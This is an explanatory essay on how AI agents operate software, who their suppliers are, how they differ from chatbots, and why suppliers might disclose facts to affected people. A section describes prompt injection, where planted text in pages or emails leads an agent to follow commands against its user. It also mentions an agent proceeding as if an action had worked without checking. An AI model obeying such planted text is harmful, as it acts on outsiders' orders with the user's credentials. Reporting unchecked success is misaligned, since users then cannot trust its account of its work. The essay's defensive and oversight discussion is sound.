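# AI agents that act in other software: how they differ from chatbots, and who should know what about their suppliers

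## How an AI agent operates other software

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions in software, with limited human direction. A person might ask one to rebook a flight or file an expense claim, and the agent does this through the airline's website or the employer's accounts system, using access the person has given it. A chatbot runs on the same kind of model, but it only produces text or media and changes nothing outside the conversation.

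Agents became common commercial products in 2024 and 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents, 24 of which launched or gained major agent features in those two years. Of the 30, twelve were chat applications with added tools, thirteen were platforms on which businesses set up agents for their own workflows, and five mainly operated a browser or a device's screen.

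### The model, the tool call and the loop

A language model is a program that takes in text, and usually images, and generates text. Because it only outputs text, it cannot open a website or send an email by itself. Agent developers therefore give the model, along with the user's request, a list of actions that other software can carry out. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the details it needs. When the model's output includes a tool call, which is a request for one of these actions in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model as new input.

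*Tools* (2026), part of the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for tool calls, describes a weather service that offers a tool named "get_weather", which needs a location. The model outputs the tool's name and the location "New York". The service returns 72°F and partly cloudy, which the model can use in its next output. If a call fails, the error message is returned the same way. For example, a travel tool might return the message that the departure date must be in the future, and the model can then output a corrected call. Calls to tools such as "send_email" or "submit_order" take the same form, but they also change something in the world.

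An agent strings many such exchanges together. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for programmers, the company describes how its Claude models operate a desktop computer through 17 tools, among them taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling. The cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent developer's software sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The model returns one or more tool calls, for example a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, followed by a screenshot.
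3. The software performs these actions, in order, on a real or simulated computer.
4. It returns the results to the model, including a picture of the screen as it now stands.
5. The model returns further calls, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until it produces plain text with no call in it, or until the software reaches a preset limit on the number of rounds.

OpenAI's *Computer use* sets out practically the same loop for that company's models.

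The model therefore acts on the other program only through ordinary software, whose developers decide whether it logs each action, refuses some, or holds one until a person approves it. A model can return several calls at once, and a single batch can complete a multistep action, so Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to check before each call. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked, without checking the result, and suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after every step.

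### Connectors and programming interfaces

Many online services have a programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can use to read or change data without going through web pages. A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and an API. Developers used to write a separate link for every pairing of an AI product with a service. In November 2024 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published a common format for these links, the Model Context Protocol, or MCP (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 supported it by the end of 2025. By July 2026 Claude's directory listed more than 950 services, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

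Under the protocol, a "host" is the application the user runs, and a "server" is a program that offers the tools of one service, such as a calendar. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the aim that the full conversation stays with the host and no server can see into another. A shop's server would receive calls to create a basket and then add a printer to it, but not the messages in which the user explained why they wanted the printer.

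On this route, the user logs in with the service itself, so the agent does not need the user's password. *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), an explainer from the software vendor WorkOS, describes the usual procedure. After the user logs in and agrees to a set of permissions, an authorization server issues an access token, a string of characters that works for a short time and only for that service. The agent's software attaches the token to each call. Because the token stands for the user, the agent can generally reach what the user can reach and no more. Anthropic notes that custom connectors running on a shared credential are an exception and give access to whatever that credential opens. If a service does not specify which permissions its connector requires, Claude requests a more general list that the service has published, which Anthropic acknowledges may be broader than necessary.

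Anthropic states that it collects the parameters and responses of tool calls, so if the agent searches a mailbox, the supplier receives both the search terms and the messages found. The supplier stores the tokens in encrypted form until the user disconnects. Anthropic cautions business customers that it then deletes only its own copies, and that tokens at the customer's identity provider (the system that manages staff logins) stay valid until they expire. Some connectors run on the user's own computer and keep their credentials there, but the data they return still goes to the model, which runs on the supplier's machines.

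### A browser on the user's own machine

Many websites have no connector, or none that their owners let agents use. An agent can then operate the pages built for people. One way is to run the agent in the browser on the user's computer, where the user has often already logged in to shops, email and banks. Sites use cookies, small files they store in the browser, to keep the user logged in, and the agent uses the same cookies. This is convenient because the agent needs no new credential, but it also gives the agent very wide access from the start.

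The user's browser exchanges data with the site, while the supplier's servers receive what the browser displays. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet, for example, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on how to navigate, according to a US appeals court opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI litigation. Suppliers can limit an agent's access. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, a help page for the company's Atlas browser, describes a logged-out mode in which the agent ignores existing cookies. The agent also cannot download files or open other applications on the computer, and it pauses on sensitive sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user is watching. Users can hide chosen pages from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas Data Controls and Privacy*.

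### A browser on the supplier's servers

The agent can instead use a browser on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, so it can keep working after the user closes the laptop. Anthropic's Claude Duet, a personal agent for professionals and small businesses, has such a machine, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. With this setup, the supplier's machine contacts the website and loads every page the agent opens.

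Such a browser starts with no logins, so suppliers provide them in several ways. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes a takeover, in which the agent pauses at the login form and the user takes control of the remote browser and types the password while the system captures no screenshots. The cookies persist, so the user may already be logged in when a later task begins. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work uses a secure form instead. Notebookcheck reports that a separate model first checks whether the page looks like phishing, and that the password then goes straight to the remote browser. The password manager 1Password also offers a service for agents, in which the user approves each login attempt and 1Password fills in the credentials itself, according to UA.News' *1Password launches platform for AI agents to log in without password access*.

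All of these methods keep the password out of the model's input, but the supplier still receives the account pages the agent opens after the login, including the order history, messages and balance. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* reports OpenAI's statement that it neither collects nor stores what users type during a takeover. Users cannot check this themselves, because they type in a browser that OpenAI runs. According to Magic Mirror Security's *ChatGPT Browser Assistants FAQs*, a vendor's summary of OpenAI's documentation, screenshots and action logs from the agent's own work may remain for up to 90 days after the user deletes the chat.

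Products often combine these routes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the product's tests and risks, lists a remote browser, a terminal for running code and a set of connectors among the agent's tools.

### The parties in the chain

Five kinds of party are involved in what an agent does. The model developer trains the language model and usually runs it. The agent developer writes the software around the model: the list of tools, the loop, and the screens where the user follows the work. A business customer is an organisation that uses the agent in its own systems or offers it to its clients. The user gives the agent its task. A third party is a site operator or a person who did not choose the agent but is affected by its actions. "Supplier" refers to both the model developer and the agent developer.

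One company can hold two of these positions, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT agent, but more often different companies hold them. Amazon's Buy for Me, which makes purchases on other companies' websites, drew on Amazon's own Nova models and on Anthropic's Claude, according to BGR's *Amazon's New Shopping Agent Is A Glimpse Of The Future Of AI*. HubSpot sells an agent builder that runs only on OpenAI's models, and its business customers configure it through templates. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index depend on three companies' models (GPT, Claude or Gemini). They observe that in arrangements like HubSpot's, the platform cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

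The real chain is often longer. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a connection through the Model Context Protocol can involve several servers, separate authorization servers and the databases behind them. A purchase also involves a payment company.

### An example: returning a printer and ordering another

Suppose an office manager wants to replace a faulty printer. Her employer, the business customer, has licensed an agent whose developer uses another company's model. The agent has a connector to her email and a browser that runs on the agent developer's servers. It works like the products described above.

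1. The request. She asks the agent to send back the printer she bought last month, which jams on every page, and to order a different model for under $300. The agent developer's software passes this to the model, together with the employer's standing instructions and the list of tools.
2. Finding the order. The model returns a call to search her email for the order. The connector attaches her access token, the email provider checks it, and the order confirmation comes back and becomes part of the model's input.
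3. Logging in. The remote browser opens the shop's returns page and meets a login form. The software pauses the loop while she takes control and types her password. The shop sets a cookie, and the loop resumes.
4. Returning the printer. Over several rounds of screenshots and clicks the agent selects the printer, picks "faulty" from a menu, describes the jam and submits the form. It does not ask her first. Browser agents tend to reserve approval for riskier steps such as logins and payments, as Staufer and colleagues found.
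5. Choosing a replacement. The agent searches the shop, opens product pages, reads specifications and customer reviews, and puts one printer in the basket.
6. Paying. The software shows her the merchant, the item, the total and the card, and she approves with a fingerprint. The shop receives a payment token that stands in for the card number, along with a delivery address.
7. Reporting. The agent reads the confirmation page. The model then produces plain text with no tool call, giving the order number and a link to the return label, and the loop ends.

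The payment step copies ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI opened to a limited group of US subscribers in November 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real card details.

| Step | User | Employer | Agent developer | Model developer | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Her own words and the reply | The text, if it has access to logs | Request and standing instructions | The same, as model input | Nothing |
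| 2. Finding the order | A note that a search is running, perhaps the result | Which connectors it has allowed; the call, if logged | Search terms and the email found | The same | Email provider: a search made with her token |
| 3. Logging in | The live login page | That a session took place, if logged | Runs the browser that receives the password; captures no screenshots | No screenshot of the login | Shop: a login to her account, usually from a data-centre address |
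| 4. Returning the printer | A live view or a summary | The actions, if logged | Every page and click | Screenshots and page text | Shop: the return request and the stated fault |
| 5. Choosing a replacement | The printer chosen, perhaps the alternatives | The actions, if logged | Every page opened, including rejected products | Screenshots and page text | Shop: searches and page views under her account |
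| 6. Paying | Merchant, item, total, card | The charge, if on a company card | The order and her approval, without the card number | The order page, without the card number | Shop: payment token, address, contact details. Card network: merchant and amount |
| 7. Reporting | The final message | The finished record, if logged | The whole record of the task | Most of that record, as input for the final text | Shop: a return and a new order |

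The model developer receives nearly as much material as the agent developer, though the office manager may never have heard of the model developer. How long it keeps the material depends on its contract with the agent developer. The employer's column has many conditions because, according to Staufer and colleagues, the public documents for many business products do not make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs. The shop has a record of what the office manager's account did, but that record alone does not show whether a person or a program did it.

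The table would be different if the agent reached the shop another way. If the agent worked in her own browser, she might already be logged in, step 3 would disappear, and the shop would see her usual internet address. If the shop had its own connector, the agent could skip the web pages in steps 4 to 6. The suppliers would then receive the specific facts that the shop's server returned instead of a screenshot of everything on the page.

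### Prompt injection

In step 5 the agent reads text written by sellers, reviewers and advertisers, whom neither the user nor the employer has any reason to trust. This text goes into the same input as the office manager's request. A conventional program keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes, but a language model has no such firm boundary. Whether a sentence works as an instruction depends largely on how the model has learned to respond to wording and context. An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in a page, an email or an image that the agent will read and mistake for an instruction. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude in some circumstances follows commands it finds in such content, even against the user's instructions.

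Planted text would usually make a chatbot give a bad answer, which a person still has to act on, but an agent may act on the text directly, with the user's credentials. The possible damage therefore depends on what the agent can access, which is why Anthropic warns that using the tool in applications that require a login raises the risk. Connectors are also exposed, since the emails and documents they return can contain planted text. Tool descriptions can mislead too, and the Model Context Protocol requires host applications to distrust a tool's stated properties unless they come from a trusted server.

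Developers have several partial defences. Anthropic trains its models to resist injected instructions and runs classifiers, smaller programs that scan screenshots and other results for suspicious text and prompt the model to check where an instruction came from. Anthropic still tells developers to keep the model away from sensitive data and actions. Limiting the agent's tools and requiring human approval for payments reduce the harm when a defence fails. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, 7 of the 30 agents had documented defences against prompt injection, and researchers had reported vulnerabilities to it in 2 of the 5 browser agents. Both counts cover only what was public by the end of 2025, so the real number of vulnerable products may well be higher.

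### A short history

Language models used tools in research before they used them in products. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that answered questions by using typed commands to search the web and follow links. ChatGPT gained plugins, an early kind of connector, in March 2023. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of its computer-use tool, which gave developers a general way to have models operate screens. A month later it released the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connectors.

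Browser agents reached the public in 2025. In January, OpenAI released a research preview of Operator, which worked in a remote browser, and in April Amazon began testing Buy for Me. On 17 July, OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with the company's research tool. Comet appeared the same month and Atlas in October. In September, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout for buying products inside ChatGPT, but it later shifted its effort towards merchants' own applications, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026).

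The connector standard kept spreading. With the release of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, including automated ones. The release also changed how a server can pause a call to request the user's confirmation, which made that feature practical for more services.

The personal agents of 2026 run continuously and take on tasks without a new prompt for each one. Meta launched Muse in September, OpenAI followed with Dots, and Anthropic announced Claude Duet the month after Dots. On 13 November, OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet to Dots. The user must currently approve each purchase, but OpenAI plans to let users authorise purchases in advance, within limits on price, product category and time.

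## What separates an agent from a chatbot

A chatbot only produces output for a person to read, while an agent can also change things outside the conversation. To count as an agent, a system needs both this ability and some choice about how to use it.

That is a working definition, since the field has not agreed on one. Lassiter and Bent compare two suppliers' definitions in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI stresses independence, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic counts a system as an agent if the language model decides how to proceed and which tools to use. The problem is older than language models. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes a 1995 remark by the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings that the question "what is an agent?" was as embarrassing for their field as "what is intelligence?"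 was for AI generally.

### Four properties

Many researchers have given up on a single definition of an agent and instead list properties that a system can have to varying degrees. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four. Underspecification means the system can reach a goal without being told the steps. Directness of impact means its actions affect the world with no person in between. Goal-directedness means it acts as if built for a particular objective. Long-term planning means its decisions depend on one another over time. Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching itself.

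Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and arrived at a slightly different four: autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. They grade each from 0 to 5 and score some real systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
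| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These scores are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements. The chatbot and the early agent differ by only one point on three of the scales and not at all on generality. AlphaGo matches Claude on autonomy, but its moves affect only a game.

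The efficacy scale combines how much a system can change with the kind of environment it acts in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where people must act on the output before anything happens. An online purchase by an agent fits none of these well, since neither a person nor a robot carries it out. They put Claude mainly in the mediated group, but note that its calls to other software affect the world more directly. Those calls matter most for agents that work in software.

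### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They grade it in five levels, according to the role that remains for the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk. It traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and also mentions the levels for self-driving cars.

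Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent and one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level. In the last column of the table, the Copilot and Operator examples come from Feng and colleagues. The other three come from Staufer and colleagues, who find that many products cover a range of levels.

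| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over at any time. | OpenAI's Operator |
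| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user which areas to explore and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment or pause it. | "Deep research" modes of chat products (L3 to L5) |
| L4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own sources and data. It stops only for things like a login or a sign-off on the report's format. | ChatGPT agent (L2 to L4) |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read a log or press an emergency off-switch. | HubSpot's Breeze agents, when an event triggers them |

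A higher level of autonomy does not make an agent better. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so developers can take a very capable model and make it consult the user before every action. The level is also a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do. An agent that can only use a calculator might run unattended all day, which is a high level of autonomy, and still be able to do almost no harm.

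Autonomy and skill are harder to separate in measurement. Feng and colleagues suggest running an agent on test tasks with no help, then with approvals only, then with more and more human involvement until it reaches a set success rate. The least involvement it needs to reach that rate determines its level of autonomy. But an unskilled agent will need more help than a skilled one, whatever its developers intended, so the test would partly measure skill.

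### How the AI Agent Index draws the line

Staufer and colleagues had to turn these ideas into tests, because they needed to decide which products belonged in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which they published in February 2026. They drew on all three of the frameworks above and required a product to show four properties at once:

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | At least L2 |
| Goal complexity | At least three tool calls, reliably and without the user's help, starting from a general goal |
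| Effect on an environment | Write access to a computer (the power to change data as well as read it) and a choice of tools |
| Generality | Handles loosely worded instructions and adapts to new, related tasks |

The agent in the printer example easily meets the threshold of three calls, since it searches email, submits a return and places an order from one short request. That threshold is a convention, and there is no important difference between making two calls and making three. Write access is a more meaningful boundary, because without it the agent could have found the order but not returned the printer.

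A product also had to meet at least one test of importance: heavy public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry or transparency groups. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suited to general tasks, which ruled out tools that only write code. The team started with 95 candidates and kept 30.

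For each product, the team filled in 45 fields, from price and release date to approval requirements and outside testing. They used public information and developers' corrections, and did not test how the products behaved. Seven of the researchers made the entries, and another annotator checked each one. The developers had four weeks to comment, but only 4 of the 30 sent anything substantive. The team found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, but this does not mean that the products lack those features. The cut-off was 31 December 2025, so the personal agents of 2026, such as Dots and Claude Duet, are not included.

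Chat products mostly ran at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. Business platforms were at L1 to L2 while a customer set up an agent, and often at L3 to L5 once the agent was running.

The criteria for counting a system as an agent have already changed once. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems available in 2024, using Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. It left out anything without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could already search the web. This excluded many customer-service products that their sellers called agents. The second edition covers 30 systems because it uses new criteria and studies fewer products in more depth, so the drop does not mean the market shrank. IBM's WatsonX did not meet the first edition's criteria, but watsonx Orchestrate, from the same product family, is in the second.

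### Hard cases

A chatbot with web search makes tool calls and can choose its own queries, so by Chan and colleagues' criteria it has more agency than a search engine. It is still a chatbot on the definition used here, because it only reads information and gives the user text. It sends queries to the search company but doesn't change any order, account or document. A "deep research" mode that works through many steps alone and then delivers a report is also a chatbot, even though it may be as autonomous as a browser agent.

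Product names are a poor guide to which products are agents. The AI Agent Index website lists plain ChatGPT and Claude among its 30 agents, alongside ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Given the entry tests, the team must have judged that both chat products had write access by the end of 2025.

A fixed automation script is the reverse of a search chatbot. Suppose a shop runs a script every night that copies new orders into a spreadsheet and emails customers whose parcels are late. A programmer chose every step beforehand, and the script fails if the order system changes its format. It might still look like L5 because it has write access and nobody supervises it. Chan and colleagues similarly consider factory robots highly autonomous but without agency.

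Many business products call a language model at certain points in a fixed workflow. If the model only labels an email as a complaint or a question, and a script does the rest, the product is mostly automation. If the model can decide whether to issue a refund and which tool to use, that part of the workflow is an agent.

An email program that drafts replies but cannot send them belongs with the chatbots, because a draft has no effect on the recipient until the user sends it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw a similar contrast between financial software that recommends trades and software that executes them. The write-access test is less clear here, since saving drafts in the mailbox changes the mailbox a little. The permission the user granted is a more useful guide. If that permission covers sending, only the program's current design prevents it from sending, and an update could change that.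 A program that sends the reply itself after the user clicks "approve" is an agent at L4. For a single email, clicking "approve" is nearly the same as pressing send, but one click could also authorise a long series of actions.

The hardest product to classify is one that moves from answering to buying in the same conversation. Our office manager might ask which printers cost less than $300 and get a text answer, then type "get the cheaper one" and have the product place an order. Staufer and colleagues observe that ChatGPT agent's single interface runs from plain answers at L1 to actions on websites at L4, and that users may not anticipate when a request will have real consequences. Its approval step at checkout warns them about purchases, but other actions can also have consequences. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to type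 a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go. For such a product, it makes sense to apply the distinction to each task and to call the product an agent if it can act at all.

### The Air Canada chatbot

A company can be liable for what its chatbot says, even though the chatbot takes no action. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled this out. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two flights at the normal price and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

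In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims decision from British Columbia, Rivers (2024) found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website less reliable than another. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

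The company therefore had to pay because of what its chatbot said. But Moffatt booked the flights, and could have read the policy page first. The chatbot did not sell a ticket, agree a contract or issue a refund. An agent with Moffatt's stored credit card could have read the same wrong answer and immediately bought both tickets.

### Delegated authority

When an agent buys a ticket, it relies on somebody's permission. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. People have long delegated business to employees, brokers and lawyers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a description of agency as an "ancient device for getting business done". Delegation lets an AI agent use rights that its user already has, such as the right to read her email, return her printer or charge her card.

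*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes limits on this authority. The user must be able to revoke it. She remains the party to the contract with the site, and the agent only represents her. The agent may do only what her account allows and she has authorised. The right lets her use her account through software instead of by hand, but gives her no new privileges on the site.

What an agent can do often differs from what its user has authorised. The office manager's access token let the agent search her whole mailbox, although her request concerned one order. She also didn't say whether a refurbished printer would do, and *Babysitting AI Agents* notes that such vague instructions give agents more discretion over how they carry out a task.

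Researchers disagree about whether responsibility is transferred along with authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegation. Chan and colleagues maintain that moral responsibility stays with people, comparing them to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Their view seems stronger for today's agents, because software cannot pay damages and Air Canada failed when it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

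Delegated authority changes what happens when the system makes a mistake. If a chatbot recommends the wrong printer, the office manager can notice before she orders it. If a chatbot writes malicious code, the harm starts when a person runs it, whereas an agent can hack a website directly, as Casper and colleagues point out. A person may still act on a chatbot's error, as Moffatt's case shows, but has a chance to catch it first. An agent's error can take effect immediately, unless its developer has built in an approval step.

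The error also happens under the user's name and in another company's system. If the agent returns the wrong printer, the shop sees only a return from the office manager's account. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes what the shop would need to be able to verify: that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do.

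### Is the difference only one of degree?

A sceptic could object that any line between chatbots and agents is arbitrary, because all four properties come in degrees, and that "agent" is mainly a marketing term. There is good evidence for both objections. Chan and colleagues deliberately avoid a yes-or-no definition, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude with tools similar scores. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) argues that confusion over the term hampers research and policy, and proposes minimum requirements combined with a graded description of each system.

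Gartner (2025), a firm that advises businesses on technology, uses the term "agent washing" for sellers who rename existing assistants, chatbots and automation tools as agents. According to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were genuine. Many of the current products did not exist then. Complaints about the word "agent" are much older. *Governing AI Agents* cites an English judge, Lord Herschell, who remarked in 1897 that no word was more constantly abused.

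A business customer can check whether a product has write access and delegated authority, even though autonomy, goal complexity and generality are matters of degree. The customer can ask which tools the model can call, whether any of them changes data, whose credentials they use and what those credentials permit. These questions have definite answers. For example, a connector with permission only to read a calendar cannot delete an appointment. Whatever their sellers call them, a customer-service product that can issue refunds passes this test for an agent, and one that only looks up help pages fails it.

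The customer also needs to know what the agent can change and whether anyone can undo it, because saving a draft and spending $300 both count as changes to data. The check depends on information from suppliers, and the gaps in the Index show that they often do not provide it. The check also needs repeating. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may run, and that the developer be required to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment change.

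## Why wider use of agents raises the question of who should know about their suppliers

More organisations have reason to ask these questions than a year ago. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey of people in business about their employers' use of AI. Of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, meaning that it had gone beyond experiments and pilots. The share was 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations it stayed at 22%.

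The survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 participants, 595 of them from large organisations. Chance alone could move the figure for large organisations by about four points either way, so the rise among them is probably real. But an organisation needs to be scaling agents in only one business function to be counted. Only about 20% of all respondents said their employer was scaling agents across the whole organisation, compared with 47% for chatbots. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI. Because the survey counts employers, it doesn't measure how many emails, orders or refunds their agents handle.

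### Who can count what agents do

The most detailed figures on what people do with agents come from suppliers. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of queries from Perplexity's Comet browser between 9 July and 22 October 2025. It counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, so a plain web search did not qualify. Half of the agentic queries in those fifteen weeks came in the last three, after Perplexity opened Comet to everyone on 2 October. People who had access from July made on average nine times as many agentic queries as people who got it in October, but they had about five times as long to make them.

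Five of the six authors work at Perplexity. They left out business customers, government users, people who had refused to let the company keep their data for training, and anything done in the browser's incognito mode. They report most results as shares and ratios, and give the total only as "millions" of Comet users, many of whom never used the agent. They set out to learn who uses the agent, how much and for what, not how often it makes mistakes.

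OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the company's own data on Codex, its agent for programming and other work, to compare individual users, organisations and OpenAI's staff. Anthropic has studied the use of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Researchers without access to a supplier's records have much less data. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) gathered 306 valid survey responses and 20 interviews about agents in business use, but only 35 respondents reported how many people used the system they worked on. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools that developers have published for the Model Context Protocol, which outsiders can see. It notes that evidence about which environments agents reach is still scarce, and that most existing studies cover US platforms.

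Companies that handle web traffic provide another count. In data from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, bots of every kind made up 57.4% of web traffic. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026), which reported the figure in June, attributed it to "agentic bots". IBM's *The web's top user?* describes it as a share of HTTP requests, the messages with which software asks a site for a page or a file, and relays a panel's caution that the numbers may not mean what readers assume. A crawler that copies a million pages counts for far more than a person who reads ten. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for training AI models, which involves no action on anyone's behalf.

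Narrower counts suggest agent use is growing very fast from a low base. Cloudflare's review of 2025 found that crawling in response to a user's request to an AI product grew more than fifteenfold that year. Together, AI bots other than Google's main crawler still made only 4.2% of requests for web pages. The security firm HUMAN Security, cited in Fortune (2026), found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown almost eightyfold in a year. In the same data, training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, so agents accounted for less than a third.

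Outsiders can count published tools, web requests and survey answers. Only the supplier can measure how many people use its agent, how many purchases the agent completes, how often users reject its proposed actions, or how often text on a real website misleads it. A shop can count the agents it recognises on its own pages, but it can't see what they do elsewhere.

### The argument for disclosure

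Two works provide most of the argument that suppliers should share such facts. In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt draws on the economics and law of agency, which deal with people who act for others. The economic problem is that the person doing the work usually knows more than the person who hired them. A job applicant knows more about their own abilities than the employer does, and the employer may still struggle to judge the work after it is done. Someone who hands a task to an AI agent has the same two difficulties.

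The law's usual remedy is to require a human agent to tell the principal, the person they act for, any facts that matter to the job. Kolt doubts that this remedy can work for AI agents, because nobody can reliably establish what an AI agent "knows". Pay and penalties don't help either, since software has no interest in money and often fails through incompetence rather than disloyalty. He proposes rules built on visibility, liability and what he calls inclusivity, which means taking account of people besides the user. If the software cannot have a duty to inform, the duty would most obviously fall to the company that supplies it. But a human agent owes this duty to the principal, not to the other side of the deal. Agency law therefore gives much stronger support for telling the office manager about her agent than for telling the shop.

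Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, have a wider group in mind. They define visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" people use agents, and they examine three ways to get it:

- An agent identifier is a signal attached to some of an agent's outputs. The shop in the printer example might receive a return request with a marker showing that software sent it. The marker could link to an "agent card" with details of the underlying system, the permissions of this particular agent, and the companies and user behind it.
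- Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen. The supplier's software could pause an order for fifty printers until the office manager confirms it. This works best for breaches of clear rules, and does not require the supplier to store anything.
- Activity logs record inputs and outputs for later. If the agent bought the wrong printer, an investigator could find out whether a customer review on the shop's site contained a planted instruction.

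Chan and colleagues focus on agents already in use because tests before release cannot cover all the tools and instructions that users later add. They present these measures as options that need more research and do not call for immediate adoption. Kolt co-wrote the paper and is also a senior author of the AI Agent Index, so the agreement between these works does not come from independent teams.

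Neither work sets out its case as a list, but together they support an argument with four premises:

1. Agents affect people who did not choose them.
2. The supplier holds facts that bear on the risk.
3. The people affected cannot get these facts by inspecting the agent or negotiating a contract.
4. Disclosure would help them more than it would cost.

If all four conditions hold for a fact and a group of people, the supplier should tell that group the fact. Users and business customers chose the agent, so their claim to be told rests only on the last three conditions.

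### People who did not choose the agent

Many of the tasks that Yang and colleagues list involve people other than the user, such as sending emails, posting on social media, applying for jobs and placing orders. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that a company uses to screen CVs, hold interviews and decide whom to hire. If the agent is biased, a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and the pattern may emerge only when someone compares many companies' decisions.

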